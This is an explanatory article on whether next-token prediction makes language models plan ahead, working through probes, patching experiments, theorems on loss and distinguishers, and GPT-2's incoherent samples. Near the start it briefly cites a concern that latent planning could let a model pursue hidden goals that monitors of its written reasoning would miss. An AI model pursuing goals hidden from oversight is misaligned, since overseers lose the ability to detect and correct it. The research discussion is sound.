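# Does next-token prediction force a language model to look ahead? Coherence of long text from GPT-2 to present models

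## What next-token prediction is, and what looking ahead would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Next-token prediction is the name for both this task and the training method, in which developers run the network over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. GPT, Claude and Llama are all first trained this way. They also write one token at a time, from left to right.

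In good prose, the choice of a word often depends on words that come later, so researchers dispute whether a model trained to predict the next token must look ahead. A model looks ahead if it computes something about text it has not yet written and the result affects the token it writes now. The question also matters in practice. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that a model able to plan without writing the plan down could work towards hidden goals, and people monitoring its written reasoning would not notice.

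### Prediction and training

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for". The model has a toy vocabulary of four words and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model does the same for a vocabulary of many thousands of entries, called tokens.

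Many tokens are whole words, and others are parts of words or punctuation marks. In another chapter, Jurafsky and Martin give two reasons for not using whole words alone. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not mark the boundaries between words, and any fixed list of words would miss some, because the number of different words keeps growing as more text is collected (a little faster than the square root of the text's length). With parts of words, a model can build a word that never occurred in its training.

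A model that only ever predicts one token still gives a probability to a whole text. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of a sequence into a product of next-token probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook example, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule is an identity and holds for any text, including a sonnet whose author chose the last word first. It follows, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) note in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, that some next-token predictor could reproduce any distribution over texts exactly, given enough context, memory and computing power. So we can infer very little about what a good predictor has to compute from the fact that it "only predicts the next token". The identity also doesn't guarantee that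 training will find such a predictor.

In training, a prediction is usually scored by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A higher loss means a worse prediction. With natural logarithms, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next token is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training lowers the average loss over all positions.

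Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses along a text add up to the negative logarithm of the whole text's probability. In that sense, training scores entire texts. But the loss has no separate term for coherence, and a story's plot affects the score only through the tokens that depend on it.

This training uses teacher forcing, which means the model never receives its own predictions as input. At each position it predicts the next token from the true text up to that point and incurs a loss, then receives the true next token regardless of what it predicted. If it had put nearly all its probability on "your" after "So long and thanks for", the next prediction would still start from "So long and thanks for all".

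Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish teacher forcing from generation, in which the model reads its own output, because critics of next-token prediction often confuse the two. When a model writes badly, it may have learned to predict very well but gone wrong during generation, because one bad token leads to another. Or training may have failed to produce an accurate predictor. A program that checks the model's output for errors and backtracks might rescue a good plan in the first case, but not in the second, where the model has no good plan.

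### Writing as a loop

The model generates text in a loop. It computes probabilities for the next token, a sampling rule picks one, the program appends that token to the text, and the model starts again from the longer text. Greedy choice always takes the most likely token, so a given prompt always produces the same text, which is generic and often repetitive. Full sampling draws at random according to the probabilities. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that together they come up often enough to produce weird sentences. Truncation draws only from the more likely tokens. Its common forms are top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, and top-p, which keeps the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. Temperature reshapes the distribution without removing any tokens. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from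 0.44 to 0.59.

Each of these rules uses only the current distribution, without comparing different ways of finishing the sentence. If a model looks ahead when it writes this way, the network must do so while computing the probabilities.

The plain loop also never changes or deletes a token, whereas a human writer can go back and rewrite the start of a sentence that began badly. The model conditions every later prediction on the tokens already written. It may write a correction afterwards, but the mistake remains. So if a token must fit later words, the model has to choose a suitable one before it has written those words.

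Inside the network, each token has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which the network updates layer by layer. A transformer, the standard design, usually has 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant to the current token. In their example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired" and to the road if it continues "was too wide". Their illustration shows the hidden state at "it" drawing heavily on the vectors for both "chicken" and "road".

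In attention, each position can use only itself and the positions before it. The states at earlier positions therefore do not change when a new token arrives, and later positions can still attend to them. If the network computes something at the word "it" about how the sentence may end, that result is still available three words later. The design permits this kind of preparation but does not guarantee that it happens.

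### Memory and lookahead

Much of what holds a text together depends on memory and needs no lookahead. If a story names its heroine Marta in the first paragraph and she returns twenty pages later, the model has to get her name from the earlier text. It can do so only if the first paragraph is still within the context window, the stretch of text available to the model when it predicts. The verb in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" also depends on memory, since the plural subject comes before it.

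In "an apple", the article comes first, but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word after it, which has not been written yet. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives examples showing that the choice depends on the next word's first sound rather than its spelling. English has "a banana" and "an apple", but also "an hour" and "a university". A model that has written "She ate an" cannot correctly write "banana" as the next word.

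Some constraints can involve both memory and lookahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use a couplet whose first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and whose second might be "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Using only memory, a model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then recall "fright" near the end and find "night" to match it. The model would be looking ahead if "night" was already affecting its choice of words when it wrote "dawn".

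However, a correct "an" is weak evidence of lookahead. Because people often write "half an hour", a program that only counted which words follow which would often write "an" after "half" without representing "hour" anywhere.

### Three claims about looking ahead

The statement that a language model looks ahead can thus mean several things, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. The model's probabilities agree with what tends to follow.
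2. Its hidden state contains information about later text.
3. That information causes the later word and shapes the words before it to fit.

Whether a model's predictions agree with what tends to follow is a question about its behaviour, and we can answer it from the model's outputs alone. The word-counting program's predictions do agree in the case of "half an hour".

To support the claim that a hidden state contains information about later text, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some property, such as the word three places ahead, from the hidden states. Ma and Rui did this for ordinary text by having three open models continue passages from a large public corpus. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of these continuations to predict the token a given distance ahead. Accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead the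 probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is. This suggests that in everyday prose a hidden state carries little information about exact words beyond a short range. It could still carry vaguer information, such as the topic of the next paragraph, which a probe for exact tokens would not detect, or information that a linear probe cannot read.

A probe can succeed even when the model isn't planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could very likely predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task requires no planning, because the later numbers can be worked out from the current one. A state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. In Ma and Rui's example, attention may copy a rhyme into the state at the line break after the rhyme word. A probe will find it there, even though no later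 computation reads it from that state.

To test a claim about causes, researchers must intervene, which means changing a hidden state or one of its features while the model runs and seeing what happens to the output. They can set a feature to zero (ablation), push a state in a chosen direction (steering) or swap in a state from another run (patching).

The causal standard in the third claim comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who developed it from earlier work on rhyme in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say a model does latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to output that word at some position after the next one. The second, backward planning, is that it also causes the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one the word fits into.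 An outline that the model writes first does not count, because the plan must be unwritten.

Their example of forward planning without backward planning is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it has read only as far as "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without identifying the capital. There would be backward planning only if the Austin representation helped to produce "is".

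Other researchers draw similar but not identical distinctions. Ma and Rui separate "planning-compatible" representations from "causally active planning sites". A probe can read the coming rhyme from the former much better than from other positions. At the latter, swapping in a state from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. This causal test concerns only the rhyme word, so passing it establishes forward planning but not whether the rest of the line was fitted to the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a definition that also covers the words in between. A feature counts only if it encodes a later token and subtracting it changes the next token as well. However, it is easier to show that a word changed than that it fits the later token, because almost any disturbance can change a word.

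Lookahead in the ordinary sense requires less than latent planning. If a model's state at "She ate" includes some expectation of a vowel sound, and this makes "an" more likely, then the model has looked ahead, even if it has not chosen "apple" or any other particular word. But information about later text does not count as lookahead if it affects nothing, even if a probe can read it accurately.

A test that Hanna and Ameisen ran on story continuations shows how different a readable state can be from a causal one. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple stories and asked several open models to add one sentence that introduces a new animal. Keeping only the four most common animals, they trained probes to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its sentence. For Meta's Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7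 at nearly every layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Probes for two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models scored almost as high, while those for the others did worse.

They then patched the model, replacing the state in every layer at that last token with the state from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If the state settled the choice, the other animal should have appeared. In every model they patched, it appeared in fewer than one case in ten, and the original animal usually stayed. The test is not conclusive, because several features may jointly determine the choice, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge, and the patch reached only one position in the prompt. But the sentences also give little sign of preparation. In one, a "small, curious fox" darts into a garage, a description that would fit many other animals.

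## The argument that predicting the next word requires knowing what may follow

The case for lookahead starts from the training loss. Writers pick many of their words to suit words that come later, so a model that predicts those choices well must, it seems, take the later words into account. In steps:

1. The loss is lowest when a model gives each possible next token the probability it really has, given the text so far.
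2. That probability depends on how the text may go on.
3. So a model with the lowest possible loss has probabilities that reflect how the text may go on.
4. So such a model represents possible continuations before it chooses a token.

The first three steps hold, with some qualifications. The fourth is much more doubtful, and it is the one that would establish lookahead.

### A breakfast in numbers

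Suppose that "For breakfast she ate" always continues with an article and one of four fruits: apple with probability 0.30, orange 0.15, banana 0.35 or pear 0.20. Apple and orange take "an", so the probability that the next word is "an" is 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45, and the probability that it is "a" is 0.55.

Now take a model that gives "an" a probability of 0.12 whenever an article is due, whatever the context. Its average loss here is

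0.45 × (−ln 0.12) + 0.55 × (−ln 0.88) ≈ 1.02 nats,

a nat being the unit of log loss when the logarithms are natural. A model that gives "an" 0.45 has an average loss of about 0.69 nats, and no other probability does better. So training does favour the model whose article probabilities agree with the fruit to come.

The reduction in loss can be small, though. A model that gave each article a probability of 0.5 would add only another 0.005 nats of loss. Even the 0.34-nat difference between the two models above averages about 0.003 nats per token if such a choice occurs once in a hundred tokens. The argument is about the lowest possible loss, and a real model with slightly higher loss may fall short at exactly these choices.

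The probability of a token depends on what may follow it, partly for the trivial reason that this probability equals the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that begin with the token. Likewise, the chance that a fair coin lands heads on the next toss equals the summed chances of all sequences of ten tosses that begin with heads, but nobody has to think about the later tosses to know that it is one half. Text differs from coin tosses because writers have purposes. In *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention*, Du, Mei and Eisner (2023) argue that language is goal-directed behaviour, and that a speaker's next word may be hard to predict without some grasp of what the whole utterance is meant to achieve.

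### Why equal loss proves nothing about method

A second model could learn the figure of 0.45 directly. During training, the loss at the article depends only on the article. If 45 in 100 sentences about somebody's breakfast have "an" at this point, the model can learn that proportion from the context without representing any noun, and its loss is the same 0.69 nats.

The two methods also produce the same text. One speaker might choose the fruit first and then the article that fits it. Another might choose "an" with probability 0.45 and then choose between apple and orange, picking apple with probability 0.30/0.45, or two thirds. Both say "an apple" 30% of the time, and neither ever says "an banana". We therefore can't tell from the loss or the text which speaker chose the fruit before the article.

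Du and colleagues draw a similar contrast for any agent that pursues a goal. It can plan ahead when it chooses, or it can look up the results planning would have given in a stored table or trained network. They compare the two methods to ordinary chess and speed chess. Planning takes time when the model runs, while the table requires space and training.

Defenders of the fourth step can reply that no table is large enough, because nearly every long context is new and a model can't have counted what followed it. After "The doctor had promised that one a day would keep him away, so for breakfast she ate", the next word is almost certainly "an", and the obvious way to get "an" from the proverb is to work out "apple" first. This is probably the best version of the argument, but it is about which computation is easiest for a network to learn, and the loss doesn't determine that. In this example,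 a network could also predict "an" without first working out "apple", because the proverb begins with "An apple".

An experiment by Du and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell from a model's loss whether the model looks ahead. They built a transformer that looks ahead by reading sampled continuations of the text before it predicts the next token. One test used strings of bits that represented answers to a logical puzzle, with better answers more probable. Averaged over 50 puzzles, the lookahead model with four layers and an ordinary transformer with five layers, which saw only the past tokens, both had a loss of 0.476 per token. On some other tasks the lookahead model did better than the models it was compared with, but apparently because of the extra computation, regardless of what the sampled continuations contained.

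### Dead ends

In most prose, a fluent writer can continue from almost any point. For example, a writer who has written "she ate an" and then remembers that the fruit was a banana can write "an overripe banana". A model could therefore produce a good deal of acceptable text by choosing a plausible next word each time and fitting later words to it.

Later words can't repair some earlier choices. In the couplet "She pulled the table to her chair / and then for breakfast ate a pear", changing "a" to "an" rules out "pear", and the usual fruits that could follow, such as "apple", don't rhyme with "chair". Ending the line with "an apple there" restores the rhyme but adds two syllables. Similarly, a proof by induction that starts with too weak a hypothesis will fail, however careful the later steps are. If a detective story puts the butler on a ship to Lisbon on the night of the murder, the author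 can't make him the murderer in the last chapter unless the ticket turns out to be forged.

One can state exactly how much the future matters to a given token. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) compares next-token models with energy-based models, which give a whole text one score and make its probability proportional to the exponential of that score. An energy-based model therefore takes the ending into account by construction. Blondel and colleagues prove that every energy-based model has exactly one next-token counterpart that gives each text the same probability as the energy-based model does.

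To convert one into the other, let r(s, y) be the local score for adding token y to the text s, so that a text's total score is the sum of its local scores. The next-token model then needs the score

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y),

where s + y is the text with y added. V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp q(s, y′) over every possible next token y′. The probability of a token is exp q(s, y) divided by that same sum. At the token that ends the text nothing can follow, so q is just r. This is a form of the soft Bellman equation, which researchers in reinforcement learning use to work out how good an action is from what it makes possible. V, the soft value, is high when the text so far has good continuations.

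The breakfast sentence fits this scheme. Suppose both articles have a local score of 0. After "an", "apple" scores ln 30 and "orange" ln 15; after "a", "banana" scores ln 35 and "pear" ln 20. Mismatched pairs, such as "an" with "banana", score minus infinity. Then V is ln 45 after "an" and ln 55 after "a", which gives "an" its probability of 0.45. The local scores alone would give it 0.5. In the couplet, only "pear" fits, so V after "an" drops to minus infinity and the probability of "an" drops to zero, although its local score hasn't changed.

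The equation also explains why much text needs little lookahead. If V is the same for every candidate token, it cancels out when the model turns scores into probabilities, and the local scores are enough. In ordinary prose, the values of V are close together because a writer can improvise a continuation from any of the likely candidates. Lookahead helps when the candidates differ in which continuations they allow.

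Blondel and colleagues also show that training either kind of model on the same texts leads to the same minimum loss. They checked this on synthetic languages small enough for a computer to do all the sums exactly. They take the result as an answer to Bachmann and Nagarajan, who argued that teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to plan. Blondel and colleagues see nothing wrong with the objective, and hold that a model that can't plan has failed to reach the minimum.

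This defence is weaker than it may sound, because the proof treats the model as an unlimited table in which the entry for every context and token can be set independently. A real network has to compute q from the past alone, so it must estimate the value of all possible futures as well as the local fit. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that their result ignores errors of optimisation and approximation. Exact conversion from whole-text scores is infeasible, because the computation grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text of 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) shows that the same problem arises even for a simple question about the ending. Its example is computing the probability that a text will end in the word "love", which it describes as a sum over roughly all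 the possible sequences.

### A theorem about the next k tokens

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result about whether any test could distinguish the continuations written by a model of limited size from real ones.

The test is a next-k-token distinguisher, a function that takes a prefix and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. It might output 1 whenever "an" comes before a consonant sound, or whenever a character who died earlier speaks. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in real documents. Because a distinguisher takes the whole prefix, it can check the new tokens against something said hundreds of pages earlier, so it tests memory as well as lookahead.

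The theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, which read a text token by token and carry forward what they need in a set of internal values. Choose a window k, a tolerance ε and a maximum size ℓ for the distinguisher, which is also a recurrent network and has a limit on its running time. Then a model that minimises next-token loss at a suitable size has the property that no such distinguisher gets an advantage above ε. The size the model needs is at most of the order of

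k²(k + ℓ)/ε⁴.

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the documents. Doubling the window multiplies the bound by at most eight, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by sixteen.

The proof uses boosting, in which a test that can tell a model's text from real text, called a distinguisher, is used to build a better model. Suppose the distinguisher has advantage α. Cao and Vempala divide the text into blocks of k tokens, multiply the model's probability for every block that the distinguisher flags by e^(−α), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token.

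Suppose a model gives "a" and "an" 0.5 each, then picks a fruit at the usual frequencies regardless of the article. Half its phrases are wrong. A distinguisher that flags mismatches has an advantage of 0.5 at this position, so boosting multiplies the probability of each mismatch by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. After rescaling, 38% of the phrases are wrong, and the probability of "an" has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49. Further rounds would push the mismatches towards zero and the probability of "an" towards 0.45, so a test on pairs of words also corrects the probability of the first word.

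The boosted model looks ahead by brute force. To predict a single token, it has to add up the new probabilities of all the k-token continuations that begin with that token. Cao and Vempala show how a recurrent network can do this with a modest number of extra nodes. The network keeps one copy of its internal state after the prefix and uses a second copy to run through every possible continuation in turn.

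The theorem applies even if nobody finds a distinguisher. If the best model of a given size still failed some test by more than ε, a slightly larger model could lower the loss by more than ε²/4k. That can happen only a limited number of times, because the loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero. Cao and Vempala pick a starting size at random from a long list. With probability at least 0.9, the next size up brings no such improvement, so the best model of the starting size passes every test to within ε.

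However, the network is small only in its number of nodes. Each round of boosting multiplies the running time by a factor that grows exponentially with k, and there can be on the order of k/ε² rounds.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about recurrent networks that may update their nodes very many times before each prediction. GPT, Claude and Llama are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. That is too little computation to go through every twenty-token continuation, so the construction doesn't apply to them without changes.

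The theorem also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss of all networks within the limits on size and time. Developers use gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step and isn't guaranteed to find that network. The theorem's loss is the average over the true distribution of texts, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many training documents a model would need.

At every position, the distinguisher sees a prefix from a real document followed by k tokens from the model. Cao and Vempala present the result as addressing accumulated error, since the bound doesn't grow with the length of the document. But when a model writes a novel, the prefix soon consists mostly of its own words, and the theorem doesn't cover how errors build up from there. Setting k to the length of the novel would cover this case, but the running time would be impractically long.

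Averaging weakens the guarantee further. If a model contradicts its own plot once in every 10,000 tokens, a window of 100 tokens contains a contradiction about 1% of the time, so the model would meet a tolerance of 0.05. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 multiplies the bound on the model's size by 625.

### When the right next token is too costly to compute

Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" as a counterexample to any stronger claim. In a smaller case, "The prime factors of 3599 are" should be followed by "59 and 61", and even the first digit depends on the whole factorisation. The chain rule guarantees that a correct probability for that digit exists, but for large numbers no known method on ordinary computers finds it in reasonable time.

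A writer can easily produce such sentences by choosing two primes, multiplying them, and writing the product first. Checking a sentence is also easy. But predicting one from left to right is hard, because the model must factor the product to predict the primes. Under the usual assumption that factoring is hard, Cao and Vempala prove that for long enough numbers the output of any efficient next-token model differs almost completely from the true distribution. This is consistent with their theorem, which allows the model exponential running time. They say that such a running time appears inevitable for some distributions.

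Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove a more general result. They assume, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under this assumption, there are texts that a program can generate quickly, but on which every efficient next-token model has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

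Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) give another example, from logic, in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*. They consider texts made up of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values, written as 1s and 0s, that satisfy it. A program can check such a text quickly, but to predict the first value, a model must determine whether any solution starts with it. Lin and colleagues convert any formula into a second one that always has a solution, but has one starting with 1 only if the original formula has a solution. So a model that gave "1" the right probability would determine whether the original formula has a solution, a problem for which no fast method is known. They show, under a standard assumption, that rough approximations don't help, and that more training doesn't either unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the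 text.

They also describe three alternatives, each with a drawback. A model can store the answers in a table, but the table would be enormous. It can score whole texts, as energy-based models do, but then sampling is no longer easy. Or it can write intermediate symbols before the answer, as present models do when they reason in writing, but then the plan is written out rather than latent.

These cases may matter little for stories and essays. Du and colleagues call the hard logical distributions artificial, and they point out that people speak in real time, so ordinary speech is unlikely to involve exhaustive planning. A detective novelist who chooses the culprit first and then plants the clues does resemble the person who multiplies primes. But a country-house mystery has perhaps eight suspects, and a predictor can keep track of all of them.

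### What the loss can force

The enumerating network in Cao and Vempala's proof is a benchmark, and the trained model's loss has to come close to its loss. The trained model can achieve this with any computation, and the proof doesn't establish which one training will find. The soft value V doesn't require enumeration either. It is a single number for each possible next token, and a network might estimate it without spelling out any continuation, much as a strong chess player can see that a position is lost before working out how.

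A network that estimated V in this way would be looking ahead in the ordinary sense, because something about later text would affect the current token. It would not be planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, which requires a representation of a particular later word or concept. A network that had simply learned 0.45 for breakfasts would be doing neither. Where the loss is low enough and the computation is feasible, low loss requires only that the probabilities reflect what may follow. Experiments that change the model's internal features and measure the effect on the article can test whether the model already represents "apple" when it writes "an".

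## GPT-2's long texts in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer trained only to predict the next token. GPT-2 could write a page of readable English on almost any subject, but the page often contradicted itself. An inability to look ahead might well explain this, but so might poor use of earlier text, little knowledge of the world or an unlucky token during sampling. We can partly separate these causes using the published samples and measurements.

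### What OpenAI built and claimed

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues describe four models of the same design, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained the models on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages. To find pages that people had thought worth reading, they used only those linked from well-received Reddit posts. The context window held 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words.

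OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), claimed "coherence over a page or more of text" for the samples it displayed. It also acknowledged that the model sometimes repeated itself, changed topic unnaturally, and made errors about how the world works, such as describing fires burning under water. Getting a good sample usually took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI chose the displayed samples by hand, though it considered them fairly representative.

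The LAMBADA test in the GPT-2 paper measures how well a model uses earlier text. The model has to predict the last word of a sentence, which people can do only with at least 50 tokens of context. The largest model got 52.66% right, or 63.24% after Radford and colleagues excluded very common words such as "the" from its answers. People get more than 95%. Most of the model's wrong answers were acceptable as the next word but not as the last. The full stop comes after the missing word, so nothing in the input indicated that the sentence was about to end, and these errors therefore don't show a failure of lookahead.

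### The unicorn story

The best-known GPT-2 sample is a news story about unicorns. A person wrote the opening, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in an unexplored valley in the Andes, and the unicorns speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the rest, fewer than 400 words, sampling each token from the 40 most likely. The published version was the best of ten attempts.

Much of it holds together. GPT-2 introduces a Dr. Jorge Pérez, an evolutionary biologist, who is still the scientist speaking in the last line, and the unicorns still speak English. The faults are these:

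| GPT-2's continuation | What is wrong | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| The unicorns are "four-horned" | The previous sentence names them after their "distinctive horn" | Contradiction |
| A mystery is solved "after almost two centuries" | The animals have only just been discovered | Contradiction |
| "Two peaks" surround a fountain | Two peaks can't surround anything | Merely odd |
| The herd is visible "from the air" and close enough to touch | The explorers are on foot | Merely odd |
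| The unicorns may descend from people who lived there before humans | People are humans | Merely odd |
| Their origins are "still unclear" | The mystery of what caused the phenomenon was "finally solved" | Contradiction |
| The first unicorns may date from a meeting between a human and a unicorn | There was already a unicorn | Merely odd |
| They may descend from a "lost alien race" | It was a lost race of people two paragraphs earlier | Contradiction |

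Four statements therefore contradict earlier ones, and in each case the earlier statement was still inside the context window.

The paper's appendix also contains unselected completions, which are better evidence of how GPT-2 usually wrote. Each one continues 768 tokens of a real document for another 256, filling the model's 1,024-token window. In a passage about soldiers in the American Civil War, the largest model wrote of one man, "Sentenced to be shot for desertion, he remained on active duty." It then introduced a captain who was born in 1829, "during the Revolution", and joined the army in 1836, when he would have been about seven. In 1867, two years after the war, this captain was promoted to second lieutenant, a lower rank. A completion about Spain dates the Reconquista, the Christian conquest of Muslim Spain, first to 1092 and 1095 and later to 1229–1492.

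### Measurements on short stories

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) went beyond individual samples by comparing GPT2-117 with the Fusion Model. GPT2-117 was the smallest version of GPT-2 and the only one OpenAI had released at the time of the experiments. The Fusion Model had 255 million parameters, and Fan and colleagues had designed it in 2018 to write stories that stay relevant to a prompt. Both models had trained on stories from a Reddit forum where users post ideas and others write them up, but GPT2-117 had first trained on the much larger web collection. Its average loss on unseen stories was about 0.17 nats per word lower than the Fusion Model's.

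To test sensitivity to context, See and colleagues paired each of 1,000 human-written stories with ten prompts, the true one and nine chosen at random. A model succeeded if it gave the story a higher probability after the true prompt than after any of the others. GPT2-117 succeeded in 80.16% of cases and the Fusion Model in 39.8%, while guessing would give 10%. The Fusion Model's result is somewhat uncertain, since Fan and colleagues had reported only 16.3% for it, perhaps because they used a different version of the code.

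To test sensitivity to the order of events, See and colleagues took the first 15 sentences of each story and made 14 altered versions, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences swapped. A model made an error if it assigned any altered version a higher probability than the original. Guessing would give an error rate of 93.33%. The Fusion Model's rate was 3.44% and GPT2-117's was 2.17%.

These are good results, but swapping neighbours often leaves local traces that a model can detect, such as a "she" that now comes before the woman's name. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a model would detect a contradiction between the first page and the third. Both tests also measure probabilities on text that people wrote, so a model can do well on them and still write badly when it continues its own sentences.

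See and colleagues then had the models write 150-word stories, sampling only from the k most likely tokens. They varied k from 1 (greedy decoding) to the size of the whole vocabulary. Among other things, they measured variety by dividing the number of different words in a story by its total number of words. This ratio was 60.0% for human stories and 42.4% for the Fusion Model at k = 10. GPT2-117 scored only slightly higher than the Fusion Model, although it had trained on 45 times as much data. At k = 2, GPT2-117 kept repeating sentences such as "I've always been a strong man". Its variety reached the human level at a k of about 2,000.

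But the more varied text still didn't make sense. One prompt described a world without sleep in which somebody has the first dream. With k at 1,000, the narrator of GPT2-117's story hires a dog and uses it to try to drive a car through a lawn. See and colleagues found that such text matched human writing on most of their statistics but lacked common sense and coherence from one sentence to the next. They judged sense and coherence from their own reading, since the study had no human ratings. Larger versions of GPT-2 might have done better.

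### Loops and nonsense from one model

Different decoding rules (also called sampling rules) can produce two opposite failures from the same prompt. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave the unicorn opening to GPT-2 Large, the second-largest version. They first used beam search, which is related to greedy choice but keeps several partial texts instead of one, extends them all, and retains the most probable. With 32 partial texts, the output soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the model tended to stop immediately after the prompt.

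When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from the full distribution instead, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros", who say "Lunch, marge" and may be cosplaying. The researchers blame the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that truncation would remove. If 2% of the probability at each step falls on unsuitable tokens, a 200-token passage has about a 98% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Each unsuitable token also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict later tokens.

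Loops also reinforce themselves. Holtzman and colleagues found that the model gave the vast majority of phrases, even random ones, a higher probability with every repetition. Top-p sampling, which they introduced in the same paper, largely avoided both failures. The number of tokens it keeps varies by position and may range from one to a thousand.

The loops don't prove that GPT-2 had learned English badly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, though a typical run has about 40 tails. In the same way, the most probable text may look nothing like a typical one. See and colleagues found that the models repeated words at about the human rate when sampling from the full distribution, and they put most of the blame on the decoding rule. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) places more of the blame on the model. It notes that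 sampling reduces repetition in the output but that the texts a model scores highest still contain it, and that people prefer beam search for some tasks, such as translation.

Beam search is a kind of lookahead, because it compares whole stretches of text before settling on their first words. It made GPT-2's open-ended text worse, which suggests that GPT-2 didn't write badly only because nothing compared alternative continuations. However, beam search looks for the most probable continuation, whereas a good predictor has to weigh all of them, so its failure doesn't show that other kinds of lookahead would be useless.

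### Which faults need lookahead to explain them

The context window explains none of the faults described so far, because all the texts fitted inside it. The unselected completions only just fitted, but the unicorn story and the stories from See and colleagues were far shorter. The window must matter in longer texts. After 3,000 words, it would hold only about the last quarter of a GPT-2 story, so the model could not use a character's eye colour if it was mentioned only on the first page.

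In most of the contradictions, GPT-2 failed to use a fact it could still read. These include the horns, the solved mystery, the race of aliens and the captain's promotion to a lower rank. GPT-2 had the same problem when it summarized news articles. Radford and colleagues report that its summaries often focused on the later part of the article or confused details, such as how many cars had crashed or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (Castricato, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the coherence of fixed facts from the coherence of events in sequence. A story violates the first if a short man hits his head on the top of a doorframe, and the second if somebody goes for a run because they need a bath. A writer can avoid the doorframe error by remembering the man's height, without knowing the rest of the story.

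Other faults, such as fires under water and an American Revolution in 1829, come from weak knowledge of the world. A model could look ahead perfectly well and still make these mistakes, because its predictions of later text would rest on the same errors.

The decoding rule explains the loops and much of the wildest nonsense, and it may also explain some of the abrupt changes of topic. In one of the unselected completions, the smallest model followed a paragraph about a Civil War soldier with the end-of-document marker and then began a news report from Moscow. GPT-2 was trained on many documents, so a new subject was a reasonable prediction once the model had sampled that marker.

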